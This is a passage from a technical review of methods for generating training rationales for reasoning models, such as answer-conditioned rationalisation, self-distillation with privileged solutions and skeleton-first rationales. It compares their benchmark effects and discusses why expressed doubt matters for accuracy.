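A failed attempt can also be rescued without showing the generator the answer. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) give the reference solution only to a second model, which acts as a tutor. When an attempt fails, the tutor cuts it back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint worded like the generator's own thinking. The first hint names only the next goal. If the generator makes no progress, later hints become more specific, until the tutor carries out the single step on which the generator is stuck. The finished rationale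 contains the hints but not the failed passages.

The method produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 AIME and olympiad problems, 768 of them without a hint. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on the 2,009 solutions left after removing defective ones scored 64.4% on three recent years of AIME. A student trained by rejection sampling, using only the 768 correct solutions produced without a hint, scored 59.9%, a difference of about four of the 90 problems.

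The hinted set was also much larger, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A student trained on unaided attempts at all 2,500 problems, right or wrong, scored only 60.6%. Some of the gain may come from the help of a stronger model, since the tutor was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing defective solutions also mattered, as a student trained on all 2,130 solutions scored 61.5%.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter thinking model by reinforcement learning on physics problems, including some that it almost never solved. For those, Yang supplied the physical set-up in five different ways. This changed the model's behaviour during training, but didn't demonstrably improve its results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment was small, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

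### How far the result reaches

Matching the problems makes the comparison clean, but it also excludes the problems rationalisation is meant for, which are those the model fails to solve without seeing the answer. A problem entered the main experiment only if Qwen3-8B solved it without the answer in at least one of two attempts. A problem with a 5% acceptance rate would qualify less than 10% of the time. The main result therefore shows the effect of replacing one kind of rationale with another on problems the model can solve. Only the rescue experiment covers the unsolved problems, and it compares including them with rationalised solutions to leaving them out.

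The students were also strong reasoners before training. Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 had much more room to fall than to rise, so a large loss was easier to detect than any benefit would have been. GPT-J in 2022, by contrast, had much more room to improve than to get worse.

Lee and colleagues expected no loss on multiple-choice questions, because choosing an option needs little derivation, and they found none. On GPQA-Diamond the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2% and the answer-blind one 37.6%, a difference of about five questions. On a 2,000-question sample of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores were 54.0% and 54.8%. But Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond before training, while the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 50% in Lin and colleagues' experiments. If the test set-up kept the model from reasoning properly, it could also have hidden damage to its reasoning, so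 the absence of a loss is weak evidence.

A result from image classification is consistent with the same boundary. In *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs*, Rao (2026) gave GPT-4.1 photographs, micrographs and X-rays of industrial materials with the correct labels, and asked it to explain each label. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these explanations and the labels did better than one trained on the labels alone in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 to 4.4 points depending on the task. The explanations describe visible features, such as round dark spots in a weld, and involve no long derivation.

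Rao, who directs the company behind the study, concludes that showing the answer is essential. The student's accuracy was 57.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro explained images of gravel without the labels, compared with 77.8% when GPT-4.1 had the labels. But Gemini was right about only 24% of such images, and Rao trained on its wrong answers as well. Rejection sampling, which the study did not test, would have removed those answers and left about 4 of the 18 training images. Losing so many images is a good reason to show the answer when labelled data is scarce and the generator is weak, but Rao did not test that either.

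A programming result seems to conflict more directly with Lee and colleagues' result. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a Qwen model learned to write reasoning for a given answer by training on 10,000 genuine examples of another Qwen model's reasoning. It then wrote reasoning for answers by Anthropic's Fable 5. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 59.5% on MBPP+ after training on this reasoning and 52.4% after training on Fable 5's own reasoning. The student scored 6.6% with a different method of generating reasoning from answers, which Wang describes as often restating the answer instead of deriving it, but those answers came from a model other than Fable 5.

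The two findings may be compatible. Wang's generator learned from reasoning that came before its answer, much like Korman's inverse model, while Lee and colleagues' generator was asked for a justification. Still, Wang's evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single run, the scores are unstable (one student fell from 61.6% to 33.5% on HumanEval+ and then rose to 64.6%), and the paper advertises a service that sells such reasoning.

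As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Lee and colleagues' experiment or a reply to it. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of related methods, give two reasons why a replication would be useful. The first is that a single year's AIME has 30 questions, and changing only the random seed used for sampling can move a score by up to 15 points. The answer-blind students' AIME scores did vary, from 65% to 75%, but answer-conditioning lowered scores by 26.7 to 28.3 points in all three runs, a drop too large and consistent to be seed noise. The second is that Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is random, so findings need checking in other families. Five of Lee and colleagues' eight models are Qwen models or built on one. GLM and Nemotron lost 12 and 18 points, but each result comes from a single run.

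The closest independent evidence comes from a different training method. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt problems without seeing the answer, then trained it to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that had seen a worked solution. All five thinking models in their main experiment lost accuracy on AIME and a similar contest, by 0.8 to 6.4 points on average. Two instruction-tuned models that don't write long reasoning gained about half a point each on Countdown puzzles. The thinking models lost less accuracy when the copy saw only the final answer than when it saw the full solution.

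## Showing a full solution and the loss of expressed doubt

In Lee and colleagues' maths experiment, the generator saw only the final answer. Many datasets also contain a worked solution that the generator could see. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a model with a whole solution in its prompt writes short, confident rationales with few expressions of doubt. Fine-tuning on those rationales cut the model's AIME score by more than half.

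### How much the prompt reveals

Kim and colleagues first define how informative a prompt is. Let *c* be the extra material in the prompt and *Z* an ideal correct response to the question *x*. The informativeness of *c* is

*I*(*Z*; *c* | *x*) = *H*(*Z* | *x*) − *H*(*Z* | *x*, *c*)

where *H* is entropy, here measured over whole responses instead of single tokens. Suppose four responses seem equally likely to be the ideal one, which gives an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. A hint that rules out two of them lowers the entropy to log 2, or 0.69, so the hint's informativeness is also 0.69. A full solution that leaves only one candidate has an informativeness of 1.39.

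The team doesn't calculate this quantity for real prompts, but uses it to rank four of them. Neither part of a solution nor a rewrite based on the whole solution can be more informative than the whole solution. These rules don't determine whether the rewrite is more informative than the part, so the order of the middle two rows below is an assumption.

The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which attempted 100 maths problems that it had solved in one to four of eight earlier attempts.

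| Added to the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution's final write-up, without the thinking before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The last column counts ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". In support of this choice, GPT-5 picked out more than 99,000 expressions of doubt in reasoning by eight models, and most of the common ones contained at least one of the ten words. The count is crude, since "check" and "likely" can appear in confident sentences. But the model's entropy at these words averaged 1.34 in unguided text, about 3.5 times its overall average,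 so they tend to occur where the model is unsure how to continue.

Shorter responses contain fewer of these words, but the rate also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens without guidance to fewer than 5 with the full solution. In one problem, the model had to count the ways to place eight rooks on same-coloured squares of a 9 × 9 board so that none attacks another. Without guidance, it considered several general methods before noticing that the squares of one colour split into two separate groups. With the solution in its prompt, it used the split almost immediately. Both responses reached the correct total, 40,320.

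The model still reasoned at nearly full length after seeing the final write-up, which averaged only 640 tokens and would normally include the answer. The shortening therefore came mainly from the thinking in the solution. Kim and colleagues also used a neutral prompt, which gave the correct solution and asked the model to solve the question. Similar wording did little harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt contained only an answer, but it offers much less protection when the prompt contains a derivation to follow. Asking for a detailed solution from scratch, with as much uncertainty as possible, raised the average only to 3,098 tokens and 31.4 uncertainty words.

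### Fine-tuning on guided solutions

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on 800 correct responses. One set was written without guidance and the other with the full solution in the prompt. AMC is an easier contest in the same series as AIME.

| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
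| Trained on unguided responses | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Trained on guided responses | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

The guided student scored 25 points lower than the unguided one on MATH-500. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same model lost only 7 points on that benchmark when the generator saw just the answer. The comparison is rough because the untrained model scored quite differently in the two teams' test set-ups. Still, showing the generator a full solution instead of just the answer evidently didn't make the rationales better training data.

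The guided responses were also much shorter, averaging roughly 2,000 tokens against 12,000 for the unguided ones. A student trained on them might learn to stop early, whether or not it used words that express doubt. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation in their own experiment, but their two sets of rationales probably differed by fewer than 2,000 tokens, compared with about 10,000 here. To separate the effects of doubt and length, Kim and colleagues would have needed to train a third student on unguided responses of about 2,000 tokens. The two training sets may also have covered different problems, since the model solved far more problems with guidance.

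### Doubt or length?

Kim and colleagues tried to isolate doubt by penalising the ten words during ordinary GRPO training, with no solution in any prompt. At each uncertainty word, the team changed GRPO's weight to

min(*A*, −0.5)

where *A* is the usual weight. A "wait" in a correct attempt therefore gets −0.5 instead of a positive weight, so training discourages the word even in successful solutions.

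Accuracy fell, though by less than when the team trained the model to match a copy that saw the solution. Suppressing the words therefore does some damage even when nobody shows the model a solution. The responses also got shorter again, so the drop could have come from the loss of expressed doubt or from the shorter length. Penalising ten equally common but neutral words would have been a useful control.

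The effects of losing expressed doubt and of shortening the response may not be fully separable. "Wait" often opens a passage in which the model checks its work, so discouraging the word also removes the passage. On this view, losing doubt does harm partly by shortening the response.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Three models without reasoning training also got worse, but only by two to four of the 30 problems. Copying can't explain these losses, since no prompt contained a solution. But the instruction probably shortened the responses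 as well as removing expressed doubt.

The same paper has a test in which length matters much less. The team took failed attempts by two Qwen base models, cut them off at various points and inserted a short remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. When the cut came nine-tenths of the way through, almost none reached it without a remark, so the few added words did help. However, the team tried this only on wrong attempts, so the test can't show whether the remark would also turn correct attempts wrong. When the reasoning models expressed doubt in their normal output without a visible error, the work was actually wrong only about a quarter of the time.

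Together, these experiments are good evidence that expressed doubt helps a model find its mistakes, but they don't show how much of the 31-point gap on AIME 2024 comes from losing that doubt.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

A developer can use a solution without training the student on text that someone wrote while looking at it. In on-policy self-distillation, the method that Kaur and colleagues tested, the student does all the writing:

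1. The student attempts the problem without seeing the solution.
2. A copy of the same model receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in the attempt.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's.

If *h*ₜ is the question plus the student's text before position *t*, and *c* is the solution, one common form of the loss is

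Σₜ KL(*p*(· | *h*ₜ) ‖ *p*(· | *h*ₜ, *c*))

Training raises or lowers the probability of each possible token *v* according to log [*p*(*v* | *h*ₜ, *c*) / *p*(*v* | *h*ₜ)]. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.2, and the copy, whose input includes the full solution, gives it 0.02. The logarithm is −2.3, so training makes the word less likely there, whether or not the attempt is correct. Kim and colleagues found that the student's and the copy's predictions differed unusually strongly on uncertainty words, with a divergence at "Hmm" of up to 6.8 times the average.

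*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to three advantages: it provides a signal at every token, needs no stronger model, and trains the student on situations the student itself gets into. Rejection sampling with the student's own attempts shares the last two advantages, but it treats every token of a kept solution alike.

### Gains in chemistry, losses in mathematics

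*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced a version called SDPO, which needs no solutions from a dataset. If one of the student's attempts at a question succeeds, the copy receives that attempt as the solution. The copy can also receive feedback, such as an error message from a failed program.

Five hours of SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions from 41.2% to 80.9%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. Olmo3-7B-Instruct, an open model from another family, rose from 22.8% to 80.0% with SDPO but reached less than 58% with GRPO. SDPO's responses were also up to 11 times shorter. In one example, the GRPO model used "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues concluded that much of the hesitation in GRPO's responses was filler.

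When Kim and colleagues applied SDPO to a broad set of maths problems, responses got shorter but accuracy fell. When the copy could see the full solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score, while GRPO raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode lost about 12%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version lost 46%. Hiding the thinking part of the solution from the copy reduced the loss in accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

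One AIME problem shows how a missing check can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, read the same way, add up to 99. The first condition requires the digits in each column to add up to 9. The second then requires the digits in the top row to add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The SDPO-trained model worked out both facts, but it ignored the condition on the top row, counted 10 choices for each column and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It then tested its reasoning on the example grid in the question, which couldn't reveal the mistake because it satisfies both conditions. The GRPO-trained model, which kept questioning its work, got 45.

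### Narrow tasks and broad ones

Kim and colleagues explain the conflicting results by task coverage, the range of problems in the training and test sets. The 2,400 chemistry questions covered only six main types, which appeared in both training and testing. The maths training set had about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used new ones. A model can learn a short routine for a familiar type of question and has little need for doubt, but on an unfamiliar problem it still has to find an approach and notice when one fails.

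To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, the model scored lower after SDPO than before training, and the drop was largest with the fewest training problems. SDPO with a small training set therefore does well only when the test problems resemble the training problems.

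In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry and tested it on other subjects too.

| Tested on | Before training | GRPO on chemistry | SDPO on chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 68.9% | 77.7% |
| Biology | 30.5% | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 62.3% | 36.0% |
| Physics | 59.2% | 60.3% | 46.6% |
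| Tool use | 57.9% | 59.1% | 30.6% |

SDPO did have an advantage in chemistry, but it came with large losses almost everywhere else. The drop in tool use is less certain, because that score varied by about 20 points between runs. When trained on biology, physics or materials science, SDPO scored about the same as GRPO on that subject.

The pattern was similar in programming. Hübotter and colleagues reported 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, but they trained and tested on the same 131 problems, withholding only some of the test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on problems it hadn't trained on, GRPO gained 3.7 points and SDPO lost 2.5.

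Hübotter and colleagues checked for lost abilities and found slightly less damage from SDPO than from GRPO, with an average difference of 0.6 points. Their tests covered following instructions, writing and general knowledge, so the results don't contradict the finding that SDPO's gains transfer poorly to other reasoning tasks.

### Whether lost doubt explains the damage

Kaur and colleagues' findings fit Kim and colleagues' account. The more of a solution the copy saw, the fewer points remained where a thinking model's reasoning might change direction. Instruction-tuned models, which branch less to begin with, hardly changed.

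In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave the copy six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to the complete reasoning. Every version lowered the probability of words such as "wait", both when the student answered directly and when it wrote long thinking. Training improved accuracy in the first case and reduced it in the second, so lowering the probability of these words can't by itself explain the difference.

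Zhang and colleagues also removed or reduced the loss at those words, and the trained model used them about as often as before, with no gain in accuracy. But they tried this only with direct answers, where there was no damage to repair, and used a single small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one run per setting. The result shows that sparing particular words doesn't bring back the habit of reconsidering, but not that the habit is unimportant.

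*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes another explanation, that a student learning from such copies can only learn an average of the copies' behaviour across problems because it never sees the solutions. The content of any one solution would mostly cancel out in that average, but a confident manner common to all the copies would remain.

### How one method gained in mathematics

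Gains on AIME had been reported for a second method, OPSD, even though its copy was given a full reference solution. The copy also had thinking mode on, while the student had it off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two differences separately for Qwen3-8B and tested the students with thinking mode off. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a similar contest. The untrained model averaged 19.3%.

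| What the copy sees | Copy with thinking on | Copy with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gain came from thinking mode. Showing the copy the correct solution worked no better than showing it an irrelevant one, and the student did best when the copy saw neither. Kim and colleagues likewise found that accuracy declined throughout training when both the student and the copy used thinking mode.

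The solution is sometimes useful, though. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 1.8 points without a solution and by 3.1 points with a polished one, but that difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, showing the complete reasoning added 2 points midway through training.

### Showing the copy less

Researchers who favour self-distillation have proposed several repairs. Robert and Qader review them and advise against using the basic method in production without safeguards. Most of the repairs limit what the copy sees or how closely the student follows it:

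- **AR-OPD** compares a copy that has seen half of a reasoning trace, without the answer, with one that has seen everything. The student's target starts from the first copy's probabilities and moves 60% of the way to the second's. If the copies give "wait" probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, the target is 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.18, or about 0.09.
- **Purified OPSD** also consults a copy that sees the answer but not the problem. Whatever that copy predicts can't come from reasoning about the problem, so the method removes its influence. The student's use of uncertainty words then stays stable.
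- **ATESD** adjusts how much of the solution the copy sees as training proceeds, showing more when the student stalls. It gained 0.95 to 2.33 points on three Qwen3 models.
- **Aligned critiques** replace the solution with a corrected version of the student's own attempt, which keeps the correct steps word for word. This beat the full solution by 5.27 points, but it needs a model that can find the errors.

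Beating a copy that sees the full solution is weak evidence that a repair works, because a copy that sees no solution can also do so. *DOPD* (2026) tries to separate what a teacher model knows from what it has only been shown, and it includes a comparison with no extra information. According to Robert and Qader, showing the teacher the final answer lowered the student's score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, from 63.0 to 59.5, while step-by-step hints without the calculations raised it to 71.3. But the teacher was a stronger model, so the result may not carry over to a model learning from a copy of itself.

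## Writing reasoning backward when answers cannot be checked

In mathematics, a developer who worries about showing the model an answer can instead have it attempt problems without seeing the answers, then use a checker on the results. Essays, advice and stories have no such checker, but a good response often already exists, such as a popular story or a strong model's polished reply. The easiest way to get reasoning for that response is to show it to a model and ask how someone might have arrived at it.

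In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used rejection sampling for arithmetic and letter puzzles. They used rationalisation for a writing task, which asked for a sentence on a given topic that illustrated two literary or rhetorical devices, because comparing a sentence with a reference sentence doesn't show whether it is any good.

Peng and colleagues studied how rationalisation affects the reasoning in such cases. For each of their LMArena queries, the model Qwen3-Max wrote several responses, scored them and merged the best parts, over several rounds. No single line of reasoning produced the final response, so a model has to write one by working backward from it.

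### Three measures of dependence on the response

Peng and colleagues measure how much a rationale *z* depends on the response *y* that its writer could see. Their three measures are word overlap, steering and predictability, which they call lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

**Word overlap** is the share of the response's distinctive wording that turns up in the rationale:

Σ *r*(*w*) · min(*n*_z(*w*), *n*_y(*w*)) / Σ *r*(*w*) · *n*_y(*w*)

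The sums cover the response's content words, except those already in the query. The counts *n*_z(*w*) and *n*_y(*w*) are the number of times word *w* appears in the rationale and the response, and the weight *r*(*w*) is larger for rarer words. Suppose a dinner suggestion contains "rice", "risotto" and "saffron" once each, with weights of 2, 5 and 6. A rationale that mentions rice and risotto scores 7/13, or 54%.

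**Steering** is the average fall in next-token entropy when the response is visible:

(1/*T*) Σₜ [*H*(*p*(· | *h*ₜ)) − *H*(*p*(· | *h*ₜ, *y*))]

where *T* is the rationale's length and *h*ₜ is the query plus the rationale up to position *t*. If seeing the response lowers the entropy at one position from 0.50 to 0.23, that position contributes 0.27. To save computing time, the team took this measurement at only five points in each rationale.

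**Predictability** works in the other direction, from the rationale to the response. Let *ℓ*(*c*) be the average log-probability, in bits per token, that a model gives the response after reading text *c*. The score is

[*ℓ*(*x*, *z*) − *ℓ*(*x*)] / −*ℓ*(*x*)

with negative values set to zero. If the response averages 3 bits of surprise per token after the query alone and 2.7 after the query and the rationale, the score is 10%.

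Valid reasoning also makes the answer predictable and so raises the score, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Attempt A at the problem of Jeff and Brad makes the answer 80 almost certain, and RAVR rewards rationales for this. Answer-blind rationales scored only about 0.3% on average, but on open-ended tasks a writer who hasn't seen the reference response will usually plan a different one, which could be just as good. A high score may therefore mean that the rationale copies the response, or only that it is a good plan for that response.

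### Telling the model to hide the answer

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer. One of the team's prompts says three times that the explanation must not hint at the solution. A stronger version threatens the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

The table gives results for 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rationales. On this scale, 0 is the average for answer-blind rationales and 50 is the middle of the four methods. (The word-overlap scores are lower because the team capped each rationale's score before averaging.)

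| Request to the generator | Word overlap | Steering | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without giving it away | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with the threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The hiding instructions slightly reduced word overlap and predictability but increased steering. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid revealing an answer, a model may have to keep track of it. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that telling the generator to withhold the answer did more harm than two prompts without that rule.

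The increase in steering is small, however. Before rescaling, the average entropy gap rose from 0.315 to 0.347, about a tenth. In a repeat of the test on Qwen3-8B, the threat raised the rescaled score only from 49.6 to 50.4. Two language models judged how much the rationales seemed to depend on the answer. With the milder hiding prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rated this dependence slightly higher than with the plain request, while GPT-5.4 rated it slightly lower.

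The claim has also changed since an earlier abstract, still on the conference website, in which Peng and colleagues reported that hiding instructions increase both predictability and a different entropy measure. The team later dropped that measure because it tracked the length of the rationale and the apparent increase largely disappeared after recalibration. The current steering measure suits the question better because it compares the same text with and without the answer. We can safely conclude that hiding instructions do little to make a rationale independent of the answer. It is much less certain that they make it more dependent, and nobody has looked inside a model for the monitoring that the white-bear explanation predicts.

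*SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes discarding answer-conditioned rationales that share too many tokens with the answer. This filter removes crude copying, but the answer could still have steered a rationale throughout, even if it passes.

### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' own remedy is to give the model something else to follow. It works in two stages:

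1. The model sees the query and the response and writes a skeleton of 6 to 12 short lines. Each line has one of eight tags, such as planning, retrieval, inference or backtracking, and describes an operation without its result. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed, but "calculate 0.5" is not.
2. The model expands the skeleton into a full rationale, with one paragraph per line.

The response stays in the prompt during both stages. The team proves a limit on how much information about it can pass through a skeleton of *n* lines:

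*n* · log₂ 8 + Σ *ε*ᵢ bits

The first term covers the choice of tags, and *ε*ᵢ is the information revealed by the wording of line *i*. The tags in a ten-line skeleton can carry at most 30 bits, far less than a long essay contains. But 10 bits are enough to specify any AIME answer, so the bound is reassuring only for long responses. It also does not limit what the model copies from the response in the second stage.

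The case for skeletons therefore rests on the measurements. Skeletons lowered all three scores without making the rationales too vague to be useful. Of the skeleton-based rationales, 98.9% still pointed toward the same kind of response as the reference, compared with 99.6% of plain explanations.

Models sometimes leave out tags or put details of the answer in the skeleton, so the team also made a distilled version. Qwen3-Max wrote reasoning for a set of queries and responses, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model converted that reasoning into skeletons. The team fine-tuned the 235B model on the results and used it to write skeletons and rationales for 100,000 new queries.

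The next table shows Qwen3-8B's scores after training on each kind of rationale. In ArenaHard, a language model judges responses to 750 difficult user queries. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation.

| Training rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 58.1% | 70.0% |
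| Plain explanation | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5% | 33.3% |
| Hiding instruction | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0% | 35.0% |
| Hiding instruction with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6% | 44.2% |

The skeleton methods beat plain explanation on every benchmark tested. The hiding instructions had mixed effects. With the threat, ArenaHard scores rose for all four student models, while MultiChallenge scores fell for all four. This suggests that more steering does not simply make the training data worse.

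The distilled version's lead is harder to interpret because its generator had learned from Qwen3-Max's reasoning, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model rather than from the skeletons. In the team's formulas, the student in this version also has the response in its training input, another difference from ordinary rationalisation. The structure does seem to matter, because the ArenaHard score dropped from 59.5 to 52.2 when the skeleton was mixed in with the reasoning instead of coming first.

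### Sampling with a judge instead of a checker

Rejection sampling can still work on open-ended tasks if a language model picks the best attempt. Peng and colleagues tried this on a subset of 16,000 queries. Qwen3-Max-Preview made three attempts at each query without seeing the answer, then chose the one it judged best. The researchers then repeated the comparison with Kimi 2.5 as both teacher and judge.

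| Training data | ArenaHard, Qwen3-Max-Preview | ArenaHard, Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer-blind attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three answer-blind attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Plain explanation | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Skeleton | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

With both teachers, plain rationalisation did worse than a single answer-blind attempt, even though it is meant to exploit a better response. This is the study's closest match to Lee and colleagues' comparison, and the result is in the same direction, though the gap is only 1 to 2 points. It doesn't isolate the effect of showing the answer, because the attempts and the explanations presumably came with different final responses.

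The prompted skeleton beat the best of three attempts by 1.5 points with one teacher and 0.4 with the other. Those margins are small enough that a developer might prefer to sample a few more attempts. Only the distilled version had a clear lead, but it required training a 235B generator.

A judge model is a weaker filter than an answer checker because it can give higher scores to a confident style or to writing like its own. Scores on the ArenaHard benchmark may be biased in the same way, since they also come from a judge model.

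### Does rationalisation damage other abilities?

The most worrying result is on AIME 2025, where training on plain explanations cut Qwen3-8B's score from 70.0% to 33.3% (from 21 of the 30 problems to 10). Peng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training on rationalised text teaches the model a harmful style that is direct and confident, with little exploration. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish it.

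The training queries came from a general chat site and, as the team notes, contained little competition mathematics. The rationales were also short. Plain explanations averaged about 380 tokens in the analysis of the three measures, whereas a reasoning model can use more than ten thousand on a hard problem. Training ran for up to four passes through 100,000 examples in batches of 256, or at most about 1,560 parameter updates, compared with about 20 in Lee and colleagues' experiment. That much training on short replies to chat queries could make a model worse at long mathematical reasoning even if nobody had shown the generator an answer.

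To separate these explanations, the team would have needed to train another student on answer-blind rationales of similar length for the same queries, then test it on AIME. They had answer-blind attempts for the 16,000-query subset but reported only ArenaHard scores for them.

Comparing the rationalised students with each other gives better evidence, because they trained on the same queries. The distilled skeleton scored about 11 points higher on AIME than the plain explanation, so the way a rationale is written matters. But training on the distilled skeleton still left Qwen3-8B almost 26 points below where it started. Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3% to 56.7% with both the prompted skeleton and the plain explanation.

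GPQA-Diamond also fell, from 58.1% to 49.5%, about 17 of its 198 questions. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on the same test, but they compared two trained students, whereas Peng and colleagues compared a trained student with the untrained model. Lee and colleagues' answer-blind student fell further below the untrained model than their answer-conditioned student did, so a drop after training does not by itself show that seeing the answer caused it.

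The training data also differed, with maths problems in one experiment and chat queries in the other. The tests differed too, since Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% before the additional training in Lee and colleagues' set-up and 58.1% in Peng and colleagues'. Given these differences, both results could be correct.

### Reconstructing the plan behind a finished text

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) used rationalisation to train a writing model, DeepWriter-8B. They collected stories from a Reddit forum, using upvotes as a rough guide to quality, and took other texts from public datasets and out-of-copyright books. For each book, they used GPT-4o to write a request that the book's opening might have answered.

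They then searched for a rationale that would make the finished text as predictable as possible:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the request and the text and writes a first version of the thinking behind it.
2. It proposes rewrites of one segment of that thinking.
3. The search keeps whichever version, old or new, gives the finished text the lowest perplexity.
4. The search moves on to other segments, and stops when the perplexity is low enough or it reaches a limit on rounds.

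Perplexity here is 2 to the power of −*ℓ*(*x*, *z*), where *ℓ* is the average log-probability in Peng and colleagues' predictability score. Cutting the average surprise from 3 bits per token to 2.7 lowers the perplexity from 8 to about 6.5 and raises the predictability score from 0 to 10%. Wang and colleagues therefore select for predictability, which Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

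Their results support selecting for it, at least in writing. DeepWriter averaged 71.8 across the six areas of WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing, compared with 68.0 for a version trained on the rationales as they were before the search. Both versions trained on the same finished texts, so the refined rationales were probably better training data. The search also made the rationales longer and more detailed, which could account for some of the gain.

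Removing all the synthetic data lowered the average to 62.7, but this is weaker evidence about the reasoning because the stories and essays were removed too. A student might learn to write better just by training on those. A version trained on the same texts without rationales would have shown how much the reasoning contributed.

The prompt specifies a first-person monologue, as RAVR's does, and rules out the past tense so that the result reads like a plan. It also calls for phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These restore the expressions of doubt that Kim and colleagues found missing from rationales written with a solution in view, although the writer already knows how the text turns out. Leaving the phrases out lowered the score only from 72.2 to 71.7 in academic writing, but from 70.6 to 62.0 in literature and the arts.

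Wang and colleagues mixed about 17,000 reasoning examples from mathematics, programming and science into the training data to keep the model from losing its general abilities. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the lab where Peng did the anchoring study as an intern, describes a similar precaution in a released model. The lab first improved each response through rounds of criticism and revision, after which the original reasoning no longer matched the response. A separate model then read the query and the final response and wrote a short summary of the reasoning, then a full rationale.

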